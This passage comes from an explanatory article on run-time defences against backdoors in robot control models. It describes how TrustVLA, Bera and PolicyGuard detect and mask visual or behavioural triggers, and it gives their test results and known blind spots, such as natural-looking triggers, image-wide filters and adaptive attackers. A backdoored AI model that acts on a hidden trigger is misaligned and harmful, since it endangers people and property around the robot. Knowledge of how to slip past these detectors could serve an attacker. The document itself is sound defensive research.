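Even if the episodes are independent, the bound covers only the distribution of triggers that the engineers sampled. If the tape measure comes up once in every 1,000 draws, a test of 300 draws has a 74% chance of missing it. If it isn't in the collection, the test will never include it. Attackers also don't pick triggers at random, so a bound of 1% for sampled triggers doesn't imply the same bound for attacks.

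### Repairing the camera image while the robot runs

If training missed the trigger, a run-time defence may still stop it, but only if the defence acts quickly. Wu and colleagues' trained policy succeeded in 47.4% of the long tasks when they brought it in 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, but in only 20.5% when they waited two seconds.

TrustVLA watches how the model's uncertainty varies across the camera image. The model divides the image into a grid of 256 small regions. At each layer, TrustVLA converts the activations for a region into an amount of evidence $S$ for the $V$ words in the model's vocabulary, and calculates

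$$u=\frac{V}{S+V}$$

In normal frames, this uncertainty $u$ varies across regions. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger made it almost uniform. TrustVLA combines this sign with two others into one score and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.

TrustVLA then looks for the cause of the abnormal score. It lists image regions that receive unusually strong attention in the model's later layers, masks them one group at a time, with at most 16 regions (about 6% of the image) per group, and recalculates the score each time. If masking a group brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills in that part of the image from its surroundings and passes the result to the policy. If no group works, the robot should stop.

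Fu and colleagues tested the TrustVLA defence on OpenVLA with two backdoors, *BadVLA* and one that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning. Without a defence, the policy's success rate on triggered runs was zero. With TrustVLA, it was 84.0% to 97.6% for *BadVLA* and 86.6% to 97.4% for the other, depending on the suite. TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no alarms in 4,000 clean ones. On clean runs, it added about 6 to 21 milliseconds to each decision, compared with a little over 100 for the policy itself.

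On a real arm with a purple block as the trigger, the backdoored policy completed a strawberry-picking task in 17 of 30 runs without the block and 1 of 30 with it. TrustVLA raised the number of successful runs with the block to 15. In a stacking task, the policy succeeded in 28 runs without the block, 1 with it, and 24 with both the block and TrustVLA.

False alarms may still occur outside these test conditions. In a separate check, thresholds set from five clean samples flagged 17.2% of clean cases, and using 40 samples reduced this to 2.5%. Fu and colleagues also tested two harmless patches added to the image, in 20 runs each. Neither caused an alarm, but 20 runs can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

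TrustVLA also detected all 50 triggered runs for each of two backdoors trained to keep the internal signs close to normal. This was a small test, and the paper doesn't claim protection against attackers who know the method. TrustVLA may fail against image-wide filters, triggers that are part of a task object, and triggers outside the camera image.

If the tape measure lies between the tray and the left bin, the repaired image also hides a real obstacle, so the engineers would need a separate collision sensor that receives the original data.

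Bera is a similar defence that Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested entirely on real robots. Several of the same researchers worked on TrustVLA. Bera first records the features of image regions in successful clean runs and calculates their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. It then scores a new region with features $b$ by

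$$s=(b-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

A large $s$ means the region looks unusual to the model. Bera masks a region only if it also attracts unusually strong attention in the middle and later layers. A separate network, trained on images from the robot's tasks, then fills in the masked region.

Across two VLA models and four tasks, Bera reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, and clean performance fell by at most one run in 30. On DexGraspVLA, a model for robot hands, robots with Bera completed their original task in 74% of triggered runs on average. A defence that masks random parts of the image achieved 34%, which suggests that finding the right region matters.

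These results come from only 30 runs per condition. One successful attack gives a measured rate of 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 15%. The main tests also used a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, which is easier to spot than most tools on a bench. Bera did less well against a red bottle cap. Li and colleagues attribute this to the cap fitting naturally into the scene, and a tape measure would fit just as naturally into a workshop.

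### Flagging single steps in reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not process images in this way, and its trigger may be an opponent's moves. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) therefore looks for unusual combinations of observation and action. It does not need the policy's weights or its value network.

PolicyGuard collects 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and trains a Gaussian process on them to predict an episode's final reward. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This uncertainty is high when a step is unlike the steps in the clean episodes, so PolicyGuard uses it as a warning score.

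The model takes a complete episode as input, but a warning must come before the episode ends to be useful. PolicyGuard therefore joins the episode so far to the endings of many recorded clean episodes. It calculates the current step's uncertainty for each combination, drops the highest and lowest quarters of these values, and averages the rest.

Guo and Huang report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered step higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 in three video games with patch triggers and 0.859 in four two-player games where the opponent's moves were the trigger. SHINE, which needs the whole episode, scored 0.819 and 0.796 in the same tests. One defence built for image classifiers scored higher against patches, at 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities.

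Against the attack by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, PolicyGuard detected 75% to 80% of triggered steps. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps, which would mean about 15 false alarms in a normal 150-step run on the sorting arm.

The engineers could wait for five warnings in a row, as BehaviorGuard does. If the warnings were independent, five false ones in a row would be very rare, but the first five steps of a real attack would all be flagged only about 24% of the time. Waiting also leaves less time to respond, since the backdoored agents in the video games typically failed after seven or more bad steps.

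PolicyGuard has been tested only in simulation, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Guo and Huang added strong noise to the observations. Their proof that triggered steps score higher assumes that those steps lie farther from normal behaviour in the model's internal representation. The sorting arm's backdoor may not meet that condition, because the arm carries plastic parts to the right all day. Carrying a metal part to the right looks unusual only if PolicyGuard's own network can distinguish metal from plastic. Collecting 20,000 clean one-minute episodes would also take about two weeks of continuous running.

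PolicyGuard detects suspicious steps but doesn't correct them. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action. The sorting arm could hold its part still and call an operator, but a walking robot might fall if it stopped mid-stride.
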